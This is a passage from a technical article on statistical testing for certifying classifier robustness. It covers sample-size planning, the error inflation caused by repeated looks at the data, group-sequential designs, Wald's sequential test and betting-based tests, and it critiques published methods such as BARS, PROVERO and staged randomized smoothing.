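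|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.050 |
| 400 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.018 |
| 472 | 0 | 0.39 | 0.009 |
| 473 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.050 |
| 627 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.013 |
| 628 | 2 | 0.87 | 0.050 |

From 299 to 472 copies, the test certifies an input only if no copy changes class. Each extra copy is another chance for a change, so even a very stable input becomes less likely to be certified. At 473 copies the test allows one change, and the power almost doubles. It then declines again until there are enough copies for the test to allow two changes.

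Some robust inputs remain undecided because the exact test is conservative. With 472 copies, its false-certificate rate is at most 0.9%, although the tester was willing to accept 5%.

The documentation of SAS, a commercial statistics package, calls this pattern a sawtooth and illustrates it with late flights. An airline wants an 80% chance of showing that a new schedule has cut late arrivals from 30% to 20%. Power first passes 80% at 119 flights, falls to 76% at 122, and stays above 80% only from 130 onwards. For a right-tail test at a low threshold, the pattern is reversed, so power climbs gradually while the cut-off stays the same and drops sharply when the cut-off rises.

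The jumps come from changes in the cut-off, which depends on n, κ and α but not on p. A tester who knows nothing about p can therefore still avoid the bad sizes. At κ = 0.01 and α = 0.05, batches of 299, 473 and 628 copies are good choices, while 298, 472 and 627 are the worst sizes nearby. Someone who can draw 400 copies and mainly wants certificates does better to fix n at 299 than to use all 400.

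Krishnamoorthy and Peng, in *Some Properties of the Exact and Score Methods for Binomial Proportion*, find the sample size for a given power by searching upwards from a small n and computing the exact power at each step. For p = 0.002 and a power of 95%, this method gives 913 copies, with up to four changes allowed. That is about three times the minimum of 299, even though p is well below the limit.

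### What a small gap costs

A formula based on the normal approximation gives a quick estimate of n. Write z_q for the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability q, and 1 − β for the desired power. To limit false certificates to α, the cut-off for the observed proportion has to lie z₁₋α standard errors below κ. To certify with probability 1 − β, the cut-off has to lie z₁₋β standard errors above the true p. The two distances together must fill the gap between p and κ:

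κ − p = z₁₋α √(κ(1 − κ)/n) + z₁₋β √(p(1 − p)/n).

Solving for n gives

n ≈ [ (z₁₋α √(κ(1 − κ)) + z₁₋β √(p(1 − p))) / (κ − p) ]².

*Sample sizes required*, a page in the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, gives this formula for factory inspection. In its example, 10% of the items from a production line are defective, and the manager wants a 90% chance of noticing a rise to 20%. With α = 0.05, he has to inspect 102 items, or 112 with a correction for the count being a whole number.

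When κ is small, the formula gives only a rough first estimate because it relies on the normal approximation. NIST suggests using that approximation at a proportion of 0.01 only with at least 500 samples. For an input with p = 0 and κ = 0.01, the formula gives 268 copies, but the exact test needs at least 299 to certify any input.

Mu and Lim print a version of the formula whose notation is ambiguous. They attach z₁₋α to the first term and z_α to the second, and they name no separate power. Under the usual convention these two quantiles have opposite signs, so the distances subtract when they should add. With κ = 0.01, p = 0.005 and α = 0.05, that reading gives 91 copies, too few to certify any input at all. A few lines earlier they define z_α as the 1 − α/2 quantile, which would give about 835, but they also put its value at 1.645, which is the 1 − α quantile. If both terms take +1.645,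 the answer is 3,129, and this is the reading that makes sense: it gives a power of 1 − α. (Krishnamoorthy and Peng's version has a minus sign between the terms and is nevertheless correct, because they count quantiles from the upper end, which makes the one for power negative.)

Mu and Lim also use an estimate of p in the formula, since the true value is unknown. The estimate should come from a separate pilot batch, because n is not fixed in advance if the test also counts the draws used to choose it.

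For κ = 0.01, α = 0.05 and a power of 95%, the formula gives about 3,100 copies at p = 0.005, 24,000 at p = 0.008, 102,000 at p = 0.009 and 10.7 million at p = 0.0099. The number of copies grows with the inverse square of the gap between p and κ, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of n. A gap ten times narrower therefore takes about a hundred times as many copies. At a thousand runs per second, certifying the input at p = 0.005 takes about three seconds, and certifying the one at p = 0.0099 takes about three hours.

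If p is always half of κ, the number of copies needed grows only as 1/κ. The formula gives about 290 copies at κ = 0.1, 3,100 at κ = 0.01 and 315,000 at κ = 0.0001. The growth is no faster because the variance of each draw shrinks roughly in proportion to κ, as does the gap between p and κ. Voráček describes the same effect in the width of confidence intervals, which shrinks as 1/√n when changes are common and as 1/n when there are only a few.

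He also criticises the usual practice for smoothed classifiers, which is to set α = 0.001, draw 100,000 noisy copies of every input and leave the power uncontrolled. Most inputs need far fewer copies. In his example, where the true probability is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.4, 1,000 samples reduce the risk of a wrong decision to about two in a billion. But 100,000 copies are too few for an input whose true probability is close enough to the threshold.

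Even a better test would need a number of samples that grows with the inverse square of the gap between the proportion and the threshold. In *BARS*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a lower bound for a closely related problem, deciding which of two answers is more common when their probabilities differ by Δ. Any rule that is right with probability at least 1 − δ needs, on average, at least a constant times ln(1/δ)/Δ² samples, even if sampling can stop at any point. When there are only two possible answers, this problem is the same as deciding whether a proportion is above or below one half. The same reasoning applies to smaller thresholds, because two nearly equal proportions produce nearly identical data.

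### When p equals κ

When p differs from κ, a large enough batch of samples makes the correct verdict as likely as one wishes. Mu and Lim write that with enough samples the test will reject in one of its tails for every input, but this fails when p = κ. In that case, the chances of a certificate and of a refutation are each at most α, so the input stays undecided with probability at least 1 − 2α, or 90% at α = 0.05, for every n.

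No other choice of test would help. For any test on a fixed number of draws, the probability of a certificate is a polynomial in p, so it can't jump. If it is at most α for every p just above κ, it is at most α at κ as well. (Repeating the test as copies accumulate would eventually produce a rejection even at p = κ, but only because chance fluctuations get so many opportunities.)

Inputs with p exactly equal to κ are probably rare, but the same argument affects inputs near κ. The probability of certification can't jump at κ, so it must still be close to α just below κ. With a batch of 102,000 copies, an input at p = 0.009 has a 95% chance of being certified, while an input at p = 0.0099 has about a 9% chance. Voráček objects that an earlier adaptive procedure by Horváth and colleagues, whose largest batch was 120,000 copies, always abstains on hard cases. But with any fixed limit on the number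 of copies, some inputs will be too close to κ for any valid method to decide reliably.

How much it matters that an input with p close to κ stays undecided depends on why the user chose κ. If they chose 0.01 because it is a round number, few users will care whether p is 0.0099 or 0.0101, and the answer is not worth hours of computing time. Tests with an indifference zone avoid this work by making no claim when p is within a small range around κ.

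### Which undecided verdicts more sampling can cure

*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* warns that a non-significant result can come from a true null hypothesis, a real effect that the study was too weak to detect, or an ambiguous effect. An undecided verdict can similarly result from a batch that is too small, a minority proportion close to κ, or bad luck in the draw, and these causes require different responses.

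The tester can check whether a batch is too small before running the classifier. If n is below ln α / ln(1 − κ), no result can certify the input, so the tester learns very little about the model from an undecided verdict. Adding copies until n reaches this bound removes the obstacle.

It also takes relatively few extra copies to overcome bad luck. An input with p = 0.002 fails to get a certificate from 299 copies 45% of the time, because one or two of its rare changes turn up. If the tester plans for 913 copies instead, the input fails about 4% of the time.

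When p is close to κ, the number of samples needed for a verdict grows as the inverse square of the gap between p and κ, and at p = κ more sampling doesn't help at all. Otherwise, more sampling makes a verdict more likely, but if p is on the wrong side of κ, the verdict will probably be a refutation. An input with p = 0.02, for example, is undecided in 61% of batches of 299, and a larger batch will almost certainly end in a refutation.

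An input can remain undecided because of bad luck or because its p is close to κ, and the verdict alone doesn't show which. One change in 299 copies occurs 33% of the time at p = 0.002 and 15% of the time at p = 0.01, so it is only weak evidence for the lower value. The Clopper–Pearson bounds are more helpful. For one change in 299 copies, the one-sided 95% bounds are 0.0002 and 0.016, a range that includes both very stable and unacceptable inputs. For 290 changes in 30,000 copies, the bounds are 0.0088 and 0.0106. Both inputs are undecided at κ = 0.01, but the user knows that the second input's p is within about 12% of κ and may be content to stop sampling.

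### Refusals in language models

The same distinction arises when there is no attacker and the input is unchanged. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same question. A common way to improve accuracy is to ask several times and take the most frequent answer. Liu and colleagues' method, BARS, tracks the gap between the two most frequent answers as samples arrive. It either stops early with an answer, uses the whole budget and takes the majority, or refuses because the remaining budget seems too small to decide the answer. They describe a refusal as "a statement about this rule and this budget", not as proof that nobody could answer the question.

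Their simulations support this. They ran several versions of the rule on the same simulated questions, with a budget of 1,000 samples and a gap of 0.4 between the top two answers. The version with proven error bounds returned an answer 3.3% of the time. A looser version, whose safety they checked only by experiment, returned an answer every time, with no errors. Because the questions were identical, the abstentions were due to the first version's stricter requirements.

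Liu and colleagues tested the looser version on real questions with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, allowing up to 16 answers per question. They used 80 school arithmetic problems from GSM8K and 80 harder competition problems from MATH. On GSM8K, BARS answered 81.2% of the questions and got 93.8% of those right, while the majority of all 16 answers was right on 88.8% of all 80. BARS drew an average of 6.21 answers per question, 22.3% fewer than a fixed 8. On MATH, it answered half of the questions and got 82.5% of those right, compared with 73.8% for the majority on all 80. The confidence intervals overlap on both collections, so 80 questions are too few to establish the gain in accuracy.

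The paper reports that the majority of the 16 answers was right on 26 of the 40 MATH questions that BARS refused, which contradicts the abstract's description of them as questions the model is unable to solve. On GSM8K, the majority was right on 10 of the 15 refused questions. If each refusal counts as a wrong answer, BARS scores 76.2% on GSM8K and 41.2% on MATH, lower than taking the model's first answer every time.

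## What goes wrong when the test is repeated, and planned looks as a remedy

When a batch leaves an input undecided, the obvious next step is to draw more copies and test again. Mu and Lim's 2024 method is to "increase the sample size until it rejects either side of the tail". This is *optional stopping*, in which the results so far determine when sampling ends. The bound of α on false certificates fails here because it holds only for a sample size fixed in advance.

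The 2025 paper by Mu and Lim cites two classic works on repeated testing, by Stuart Pocock and Abraham Wald, but only as references for choosing a sample size. It does not correct for repeated looks.

### Three looks at one input

Take κ = 0.01 and α = 0.05, and consider the left-tail test alone. The tester looks at the count after 299, 473 and 628 copies, the smallest batches that can certify with zero, one and two changes. Suppose that p is exactly 0.01. (A certificate would then be true, but only just. For p a hair above 0.01 the probabilities are practically the same and the certificate is false.)

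At the first look, the input gets a certificate if none of the 299 copies changes class:

0.99²⁹⁹ = 0.0495.

To get its certificate at the second look instead, the input needs exactly one change in the first 299 copies and none in the next 174:

(299 × 0.01 × 0.99²⁹⁸) × 0.99¹⁷⁴ = 0.1496 × 0.1740 = 0.0260.

That brings the total to 7.6%. A certificate at the third look requires two changes in the first 473 copies, at least one of them in the first 299, and then none in the next 155. This has probability 0.0849 × 0.2106 = 0.0179, which raises the total to 9.3%. That is nearly twice α, even though each look on its own has an error rate just below 5%.

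A tester who checks after every copy up to 628 runs the same risk, because between two of these sizes the cut-off stays fixed while the count can only grow, so no new certificate can appear. The cut-off next rises at 773 copies, which raises the total risk to 10.7%.

Discarding the old copies before each new attempt is worse. If the tester draws a new batch of 299 each time and stops at the first certificate, the three attempts are independent, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9505³, or 14.1%. Keeping the old copies makes each result depend on the earlier ones, so the chance rises less.

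Peter Armitage, Klim McPherson and B. C. Rowe published exact calculations of this effect in 1969. Statistics in Seattle's *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014) reproduced their binomial table by simulation, with 10,000 runs for each setting. The simulated tester tosses a fair coin and, after every toss, runs an exact binomial test for fairness with 2.5% in each tail. The tester had wrongly concluded that the coin was unfair in 5.7% of runs by about 10 tosses, 17% by 50 and 26% by 150.

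### Refuted within five copies

The right-tail test fails sooner. With κ = 0.01, a left-tail certificate is impossible before the 299th copy, but a tester who looks after every copy will refute the input if one of the first five copies changes class, two of the first 35, or three of the first 82. At p = 0.01, any refutation is false, and the chance that this tester has made a false refutation is 4.9% by the fifth copy, 8.3% by the 35th and 10.9% by the 82nd.

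A planned batch of five would end there, whereas this tester goes on sampling after five unchanged copies and gets further chances to refute.

Repeated testing can also refute inputs well inside the limit. At p = 0.002, one fifth of the tolerated proportion, about 1% of inputs have a change among their first five copies. In a test set of 10,000 such images, following Mu and Lim's instruction from the first copy onwards would refute about 100 robust images, each because of a single changed copy. A single planned batch of 299 copies per image would refute fewer than 10. A minimum sample size would prevent these early refutations, but the instruction doesn't set one.

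### Why endless looking must end in a verdict

With no limit on the budget, the inflation has no ceiling short of certainty. To see why, measure how far the count has strayed from its expected value in units of its standard deviation:

Zₙ = (Kₙ − nκ) / √(nκ(1 − κ)),

where Kₙ is the number of changes in the first n copies. For large n and p = κ, Zₙ behaves roughly like a standard normal variable, and at α = 0.05 the left-tail test rejects when Zₙ falls below about −1.645.

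Suppose the tester looks only rarely, each time with a hundred times as many copies as at the previous look. The copies from earlier looks then make up 1% of the total, so each Zₙ is almost a fresh draw from the normal distribution and has about a 5% chance of falling below the cut-off. Because the looks are nearly independent, Zₙ will fall below the cut-off at some look with probability 1 if the tester never stops. Adding looks in between can make this happen earlier but not later.

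The same picture shows how fast the most extreme Zₙ grows. After n copies, the number of nearly independent chances is proportional to ln n. The largest of m independent normal draws is about √(2 ln m), so the most extreme Zₙ so far should be about √(2 ln ln n). The *law of the iterated logarithm* makes this precise. With probability 1, Zₙ comes close to √(2 ln ln n), and to its negative, infinitely often. √(2 ln ln n) grows extremely slowly but without limit, whereas the cut-off of an unadjusted test stays at 1.645.

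At p = κ, a tester who never gives up will always reach a verdict. The probabilities of certification and refutation sum to 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more, which is at least ten times the α of 0.05 that was supposed to limit it. When p is just above κ, the chance of a certificate is nearly the same as at κ. When p is further from κ, the gap between the count and nκ grows in proportion to n while chance fluctuations grow only with √n, so later looks mostly give the right answer. The error rate is therefore inflated most for borderline inputs, which also stay undecided longest and get the most looks.

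A false positive becomes nearly certain only after many looks. For two-sided tests at 5% on normally distributed data, *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives an overall false-positive rate of 11% for three equally spaced looks, 19% for ten, 37% for a hundred and 53% for a thousand. If a classifier runs a thousand times per second and is tested after every copy, it reaches a thousand looks in about a second.

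### Dividing α among planned looks

The remedy is to decide before sampling how many looks there will be and after how many copies, and then to give each look only a share of α. Let the looks come after n₁, n₂, …, nₛ copies, and let their levels α₁, …, αₛ add up to α. Write Aⱼ for the event that the count at look j is low enough to certify at level αⱼ. Because nⱼ was fixed in advance, the count at that look is binomial, so P(Aⱼ) ≤ αⱼ whenever p is above κ. A false certificate requires at least one of these events, and

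P(A₁ or A₂ or … or Aₛ) ≤ P(A₁) + P(A₂) + … + P(Aₛ) ≤ α.

The first step is the *union bound*. It holds because the sum on the right counts every outcome that belongs to any Aⱼ at least once. Using equal shares is usually called the Bonferroni correction.

The union bound doesn't require the looks to be independent, so the tester can keep all the copies and test the running total. Sampling can also end at an early look. Even if the program drew the remaining copies and ignored them, a certificate would still require one of the events Aⱼ. For the same reason, the tester can always safely give up early without a verdict. The tester may not add a look, move one, or increase a look's share of α after seeing the counts. Refutation needs a separate α, divided in the same way.

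With three equal shares, each look has a level of 0.05/3 = 0.0167. For a perfect result to certify, n must now satisfy 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.0167, which gives n ≥ 407.4. The zero-change minimum therefore rises from 299 copies to 408. For s equal shares it rises by a factor of about

ln(s/α) / ln(1/α) = 1 + ln s / ln(1/α).

At α = 0.05, ten looks that each get a tenth of the error rate require 77% more copies than a single look. At α = 0.001, they require 33% more.

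If the tester again chooses the smallest sizes that can certify with zero, one and two changes, but at a level of 0.0167, the looks come after 408, 603 and 773 copies. The last two columns give the chance of a certificate at or before each look when p = 0.01:

| Changes allowed | Copies, no adjustment | Copies, α/3 per look | Risk so far, no adjustment | Risk so far, α/3 per look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
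| 0 | 299 | 408 | 5.0% | 1.7% |
| 1 | 473 | 603 | 7.6% | 2.6% |
| 2 | 628 | 773 | 9.3% | 3.3% |

The adjusted total is 3.3%, well below the permitted 5%, because the union bound ignores the overlap between the looks. The three-look calculation works for any set of cut-offs, so a tester who wants to use the rest of the 5% can relax them until the total at p = κ is just under α. The worst case is p = κ, as with a single batch.

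Early stopping does not always save many copies. At p = 0.002, the adjusted design certifies 83% of the time and draws 570 copies on average, while a single planned batch of 628 certifies 87% of the time. Planned looks are more useful when the inputs vary widely and the tester doesn't know which are easy. A handful of copies is enough to show that an input with p = 0.2 fails, but a fixed batch would draw all 628.

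### Group-sequential designs

Medical statisticians developed this remedy for clinical trials, where it may be unethical to keep treating patients with a drug after the data have shown it to be inferior. Pocock (1977), in *Group Sequential Methods in Design and Analysis of Clinical-Trials*, proposed a *group-sequential design*, which divides the patients into equal-sized groups and runs a significance test on all the data so far after each group. Every test uses the same stricter level, which depends on the planned number of looks. For an overall two-sided level of 5%, Pocock gives 0.0221 per look for three looks and 0.0106 for ten. These levels are higher than the equal shares under the union bound, 0.0167 and 0.005, because they account for the overlap between successive looks. *Sequential methods and trial protocols* covers the wider practice of repeated significance tests at interim analyses.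 Later designs, such as O'Brien and Fleming's, require much stronger evidence at the early looks and keep most of α for the last.

Pocock's 1978 paper also shows how common unplanned looks were. In a survey of 40 cancer trials, 33 of the teams had analysed their results while the trial was still running, and 22 of the 38 that answered a question about stopping rules had none. He works through a lymphoma trial with five looks, for which the significance level at each look is 1.58%. At the last look, the difference between the treatments was significant at 5% but not at 1.58%, and he calls the result interesting but inconclusive. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson’s 1974 article on sequential analysis* credits McPherson with explaining both the inflation and its correction in two simple tables a few years before Pocock.

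Copying Pocock's levels into a certificate would be risky. He derived them for normally distributed responses, and his evidence that they suit other kinds of data is a simulation. At κ = 0.01, only about four changes are expected in a batch of 400 copies, so the distribution of the count is far from normal. The exact binomial calculation is easy enough to do instead.

### Staged certification with an early abort

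Smoothed classifiers gave researchers a strong reason to stop early, since the usual 100,000 noisy copies per input take a long time. *RRISE (2026)* repeats an earlier figure of about 110 seconds per image on one graphics card. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, replaced the single large batch with stages. The user first chooses how large a perturbation the prediction should withstand, which translates into a threshold κ on the minority proportion. The procedure then runs as follows:

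1. Draw 100 pilot copies, take their most common class as the reference class, and discard the copies.
2. Draw a fresh batch for the current stage. The usual sizes are 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000.
3. Compute an exact upper bound on p at level α/s, where s is the number of stages. If the bound is at or below κ, certify the input and stop.
4. Otherwise compute an exact lower bound on p at level β/(s − 1). If the bound is above κ, abort, because further sampling would probably be wasted.
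5. If neither happens, go on to the next stage. After the last stage, abstain.

The abort in step 4 is a right-tail refutation with its own error budget, β, which limits the chance of giving up early on an input that meets the threshold. β is split equally among s − 1 tests because the last stage has no later stages to abort. With α = β = 0.001 and four stages, each certification test uses a significance level of 0.00025 and each abort test about 0.00033.

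The error bound still holds because each stage has a fixed size and uses only its own copies, so its count is binomial, and the union bound accounts for the repeated testing. No later count includes the pilot copies. Horváth and colleagues could also have pooled the copies from all stages so far, since the union bound allows it, but they would have gained little because the first three stages together have 11,100 copies and the last has 120,000.

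The last stage is larger than the conventional 100,000 to make up for the smaller share of α. Their theorem gives the same factor as above, 1 + ln s / ln(1/α), which is 1.2007 for four stages at α = 0.001. (Strictly, it requires 120,069 copies, so their 120,000 falls short by a trivial amount.)

They tested the procedure on 500 CIFAR-10 images with a ResNet-110, a deep image network. With a network trained to give consistent predictions under noise and a perturbation as large as the standard deviation of the noise (κ of about 0.16), 84.8% of the images left the procedure at the first stage, 10.8% at the second, 2.6% at the third and 1.8% at the last. The procedure drew an average of about 2,950 copies per image, a reduction by a factor of 34 from drawing 100,000 for every image. Nearly three quarters of those copies went to the nine images that reached the last stage. With an ensemble of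 ten such networks, the factor was 55, and the share of images that the ensemble both classified correctly and certified stayed the same.

The saving depends heavily on κ. For a perturbation three times as large, κ is about 0.00135, and the factor dropped to 5.3. At a level of 0.00025, even a perfect result needs about 6,140 copies to certify, so the stages with 100 and 1,000 copies can abort but never certify. The shares of α set aside for certification at those two stages are wasted, and a tester who had checked the minimum first could have given them to the later stages.

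Voráček makes the related objection that splitting α evenly over many stages weakens the test at small sample sizes. He also calls the method "only a heuristics", which fairly describes how Horváth and colleagues chose the stage sizes, but their bound on false certificates has a proof.

### When a pilot sets the sample size

Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, used a pilot in computing the certified radius rather than in testing against one threshold. The certified radius is the size of perturbation up to which a smoothed classifier provably keeps its class. Chen and colleagues accepted a slightly smaller radius in return for less sampling.

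The program first draws a pilot of 1% of the maximum sample size (1,000 copies when the maximum is 100,000). It uses the pilot to compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of the most common class. A precomputed table lists, for each possible probability, the smallest sample size that should give a radius within, say, 0.05 of the radius at the maximum sample size. The program looks up both ends of the interval, takes the larger sample size, and draws the remaining copies. It then computes the final bound at the full α from all the copies, including the pilot.

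On 500 ImageNet images with noise of standard deviation 1, input-specific sampling drew an average of 25,987 copies per image and took 250 minutes, compared with 962 minutes for 100,000 copies per image. Its average certified radius was 0.958. Drawing 26,000 copies for every image took the same time but gave an average radius of 0.917. One image's radius shrank by 0.35 with equal samples, while none shrank by more than 0.05 with input-specific sampling. On CIFAR-10, with noise of standard deviation 0.25, the average radius was 0.492 with input-specific sampling and 0.483 with equal samples of about the same size.

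These comparisons show that the method uses its copies efficiently, but Chen and colleagues don't prove that the final bound still fails with probability at most α. Their proposition is that the loss of radius stays within the chosen limit with probability at least 1 − α. The Clopper–Pearson guarantee requires a sample size fixed in advance, whereas this method chooses the size using copies that it also includes in the final count. If the pilot has no changes, for example, any changes in the total must come from the later copies, so the total no longer has the binomial distribution for the full sample.

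Choosing the sample size from a pilot and then including the pilot in the test can raise or lower the chance of a certificate. Suppose κ = 0.01 and α = 0.05, and the tester draws a pilot of 100 copies, then sets the total at 299 if the pilot had no changes, 473 if it had one, 628 if it had two, and so on. The tester runs a single test at the full 5% on all the copies, including the pilot. The chance of a certificate at p = 0.01 is then 5.9%, because the tester draws a larger sample after an unlucky pilot and can still reach a certificate. If the tester instead chooses 473 after a pilot with no changes and 299 after any other, the chance is 4.1%.

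Chen and colleagues' main version resembles the safer case because it gives larger samples to inputs whose pilot copies agree more often, so its true error rate may well be below α. But their second version, which limits the proportional loss of radius, gives smaller samples as agreement rises over part of the range. Both versions also pick the most common class from the same copies they count, which adds a slight bias when two classes are close.

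The simple fix is to leave the pilot out of the final count. Whatever the pilot showed, the remaining copies are then a fresh batch whose size was set before the program drew any of them, so the exact bound holds. In the ImageNet experiment, this would have required another 1,000 copies per image, or about 4% of the average number per image.

### Doubling the sample without an end date

Equal shares require a last look, because dividing α by an unlimited number of looks leaves nothing for any of them. Voráček removes the limit by letting the shares shrink. The tester looks whenever the sample has doubled, at n = 2ᵏ for k = 1, 2, 3, and so on, and tests at level

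αₖ = α / (k(k + 1)).

These levels add up to exactly α, however many looks there are. Each fraction 1/(k(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), so in the sum

(1 − 1/2) + (1/2 − 1/3) + (1/3 − 1/4) + …

everything cancels except the initial 1. By the union bound, the total chance of a false certificate is at most α even if sampling never ends.

The doubling keeps the price low for large samples. The width of a confidence interval at level αₖ is roughly proportional to √(ln(1/αₖ)/n), and

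ln(1/αₖ) = ln(1/α) + ln(k(k + 1)).

Since k is the base-2 logarithm of n, the added term is about 2 ln(log₂ n). With α = 0.05, ln(1/αₖ) is 9.0 at about a million copies (k = 20) and 10.4 at about a trillion (k = 40), compared with 3.0 for a single batch. Between looks the tester keeps the latest interval, which comes from at least half of the present sample, so it is at most about √2 times as wide as an interval computed from the whole sample. The law of the iterated logarithm implies that no method valid at every sample size can avoid the log-log term, and in this sense Voráček's schedule is optimal up to a constant factor.

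Testing after every copy would require more copies. The levels would have to shrink faster than 1/n for their sum to stay finite, so the added term would grow like ln n. With levels proportional to 1/n², an input at κ = 0.01 would need more than 1,800 copies without a change to pass.

However, an optimal rate for large n is little guide to performance on small samples. With κ = 0.01 and α = 0.05, the ninth look comes after 512 copies. If none has changed class, the left-tail p-value is 0.0058, still above the level of 0.05/90 = 0.00056. At the tenth look, after 1,024 copies, the p-value is 0.00003 and the level is 0.00045, so the test certifies the input. Those 1,024 copies are 3.4 times the minimum for a single batch. Part of the delay comes from the spacing of the looks, since 766 copies would have been enough at the level of the tenth look.

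Most of α has gone by then. The nine looks from 2 to 512 copies use up 90% of it, and none of them could have certified the input whatever the counts. (Early looks do matter for refutation. If the right-tail test follows the same schedule, one change in the first two copies is enough to refute, which happens 2% of the time at p = 0.01.)

A tester who knows κ can avoid the waste by starting later. The tester can take the first look after 368 copies at level α/2, the second after 736 at α/6, and so on. The levels still add up to α and the number of looks is still unlimited, but a perfect result is now enough to certify at 368 copies. The three-look design needs 408 because its first look gets a third of α instead of half.

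Voráček treats the spacing of the looks and their levels as settings to adapt to the sample sizes that matter. In his experiments the sample grows by only 10% between looks, with levels 5α/((k + 4)(k + 5)). The closer spacing shortens the wait after the evidence has become sufficient, but it requires many more looks. In the example with κ = 0.01, a perfect result certifies only after about 1,050 copies, slightly later than with doubling. He also develops tests based on betting, which need no schedule of looks.

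## Tests that stay valid whenever sampling stops

Planned looks control the error rate only if the tester follows the plan. Some tests have a guarantee that covers every sample size at once, so the tester can check the results after each copy and stop for any reason. These tests often require stronger evidence at a given sample size than a test planned for exactly that size, but they can still use fewer copies on average because they stop early on clear cases. Abraham Wald published the classic example in 1945, and most later ones are closely related to it.

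### Wald's test

Wald's *sequential probability ratio test* replaces κ with two values, one clearly acceptable and one clearly not, and checks which fits the results better. For κ = 0.01, the tester might choose 0.005 and 0.015. The values in between form the *indifference zone*, where the tester agrees in advance to accept either verdict.

After each copy, the program updates the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the results so far if p = 0.015 divided by their probability if p = 0.005. A change multiplies the ratio by 0.015/0.005 = 3, and an unchanged copy multiplies it by 0.985/0.995 = 0.98995. In logarithms, these become steps that the program adds up:

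change: ln 3 = +1.0986

no change: ln 0.98995 = −0.0101

For error rates of 5% on both sides, Wald's boundaries are ±ln(0.95/0.05) = ±ln 19, or about ±2.94. The test certifies the input when the total falls to −2.94 and refutes it when the total rises to +2.94.

With no changes, the total reaches the lower boundary after 292 copies. One change undoes the effect of about 109 unchanged copies, so a certificate takes 402 copies with one change and 512 with two. A refutation takes at least three changes. Three are enough only if they come within the first 37 copies, and four are enough if they come within the first 147.

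To see why the boundaries work, consider every possible sequence of results that ends in a certificate. Each of them is at least 19 times as probable at p = 0.005 as at p = 0.015. Adding them all up, the chance of a certificate at p = 0.015 is at most 1/19 of the chance at p = 0.005, so it is at most 5.3%. The sum includes sequences of every length, so it doesn't matter when sampling ends. (Wald's boundaries are slightly too generous. With ln 20 in place of ln 19, the limit is exactly 5% and a clean run takes 297 copies.)

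The test draws about 600 copies on average at p = 0.005 and about 460 at p = 0.015, while a single planned batch with the same two error rates takes a little over 1,000. Voráček uses Wald's test as the ideal in his experiments because no test with the same error rates needs fewer samples on average when the two candidate values are known.

Inside the zone, Wald's test is guaranteed only to reach a verdict eventually. It certifies about 40% of the time at p = 0.01, and about 27% of the time at p = 0.011, which is over the limit. It is also slowest there, averaging about 900 copies in the middle of the zone, and a single run has no upper limit. If 0.01 is a hard limit, the zone has to end at or below it, for instance by running from 0.005 to 0.01. A clean run then takes 585 copies with Wald's boundaries, or 595 with the stricter ones.

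### A threshold with a gap

In *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020) built a similar zone into a tool called PROVERO. The user sets a threshold θ, a gap η and an error probability δ. PROVERO answers "Yes" with probability at least 1 − δ if p ≤ θ, and "No" with probability at least 1 − δ if p > θ + η. It has no guarantee when p is between θ and θ + η.

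PROVERO starts by testing between widely separated values, which takes few samples, so it can decide early when p is far from the threshold θ. With θ = 0.1, it might first check whether p is below 0.03 or above 0.06, and then whether it is below 0.15 or above 0.25. If the early tests are inconclusive, PROVERO halves the intervals and tries again, and its last test compares θ with θ + η directly. Each test gets an equal share of δ. For p = 0.3, θ = 0.1, η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, Baluta and colleagues report 4,246 samples, compared with more than 55 million for estimating p to the required precision.

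A "Yes" excludes only values above θ + η, which is easy to overlook in the results. In the experiments on large networks, η was never smaller than θ. With θ = 0.0001 and η = 0.001, for example, a "Yes" excluded only values above 0.0011, eleven times the threshold. For PixelDP, a network that adds random noise to its own computation, the paper reports fewer than 1% adversarial examples with 99% confidence, but the settings of θ = η = 0.01 support a limit of 2%.

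The savings also depend on what PROVERO is compared with. At θ = 0.0001 and η = 0.001, it used 687 times fewer samples than plain estimation, which ignores the threshold. But the median image still took 83,121 copies, the number the full schedule uses when none of the early tests succeeds. Wald's test of 0.0001 against 0.0011, with both errors limited to 1%, would certify after 4,603 copies if none changed the prediction, plus about 2,400 more for each one that did. PROVERO needs more because it relies on Chernoff bounds, which are looser than the binomial likelihood, and because it splits δ over many tests.

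Baluta and colleagues ran PROVERO on 38 networks with up to 50 million hidden units, and it gave a definite answer in over 95% of cases. ERAN, a formal verifier, was inconclusive for more than half of the inputs on the smaller networks once the perturbation exceeded 0.05, but its task was harder, because it had to rule out every adversarial example. PROVERO returned "None" in its remaining cases, which is puzzling because the published algorithm uses the same cut-off for "Yes" and "No" and so can't give a third answer. The software presumably used a different rule.

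### Certificates from a betting game

A betting test needs no indifference zone. The tester starts with one unit of imaginary money and, before each copy, bets that its class will not change. The odds are fair if p is exactly κ. For a bet of size λ, the wealth is multiplied by

1 + λκ if the class stays the same,

1 − λ(1 − κ) if it changes.

λ can be anything from 0 to 1/(1 − κ), the size at which a change takes everything. The average multiplier is 1 + λ(κ − p), which is 1 when p = κ and less than 1 when p is higher. So if the input is not robust, no way of betting makes the wealth grow on average. The tester may adjust λ in the light of earlier copies but has to fix it before seeing the next one.

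The input is certified when the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 0.05. The guarantee comes from *Ville's inequality*. If a quantity starts at 1, never goes below zero and cannot grow on average, the probability that it *ever* reaches 1/α is at most α. The bound holds because the average wealth across runs never exceeds 1, even if the tester stops playing on reaching 20. If more than 5% of runs reached 20, those runs alone would bring the average above 1.

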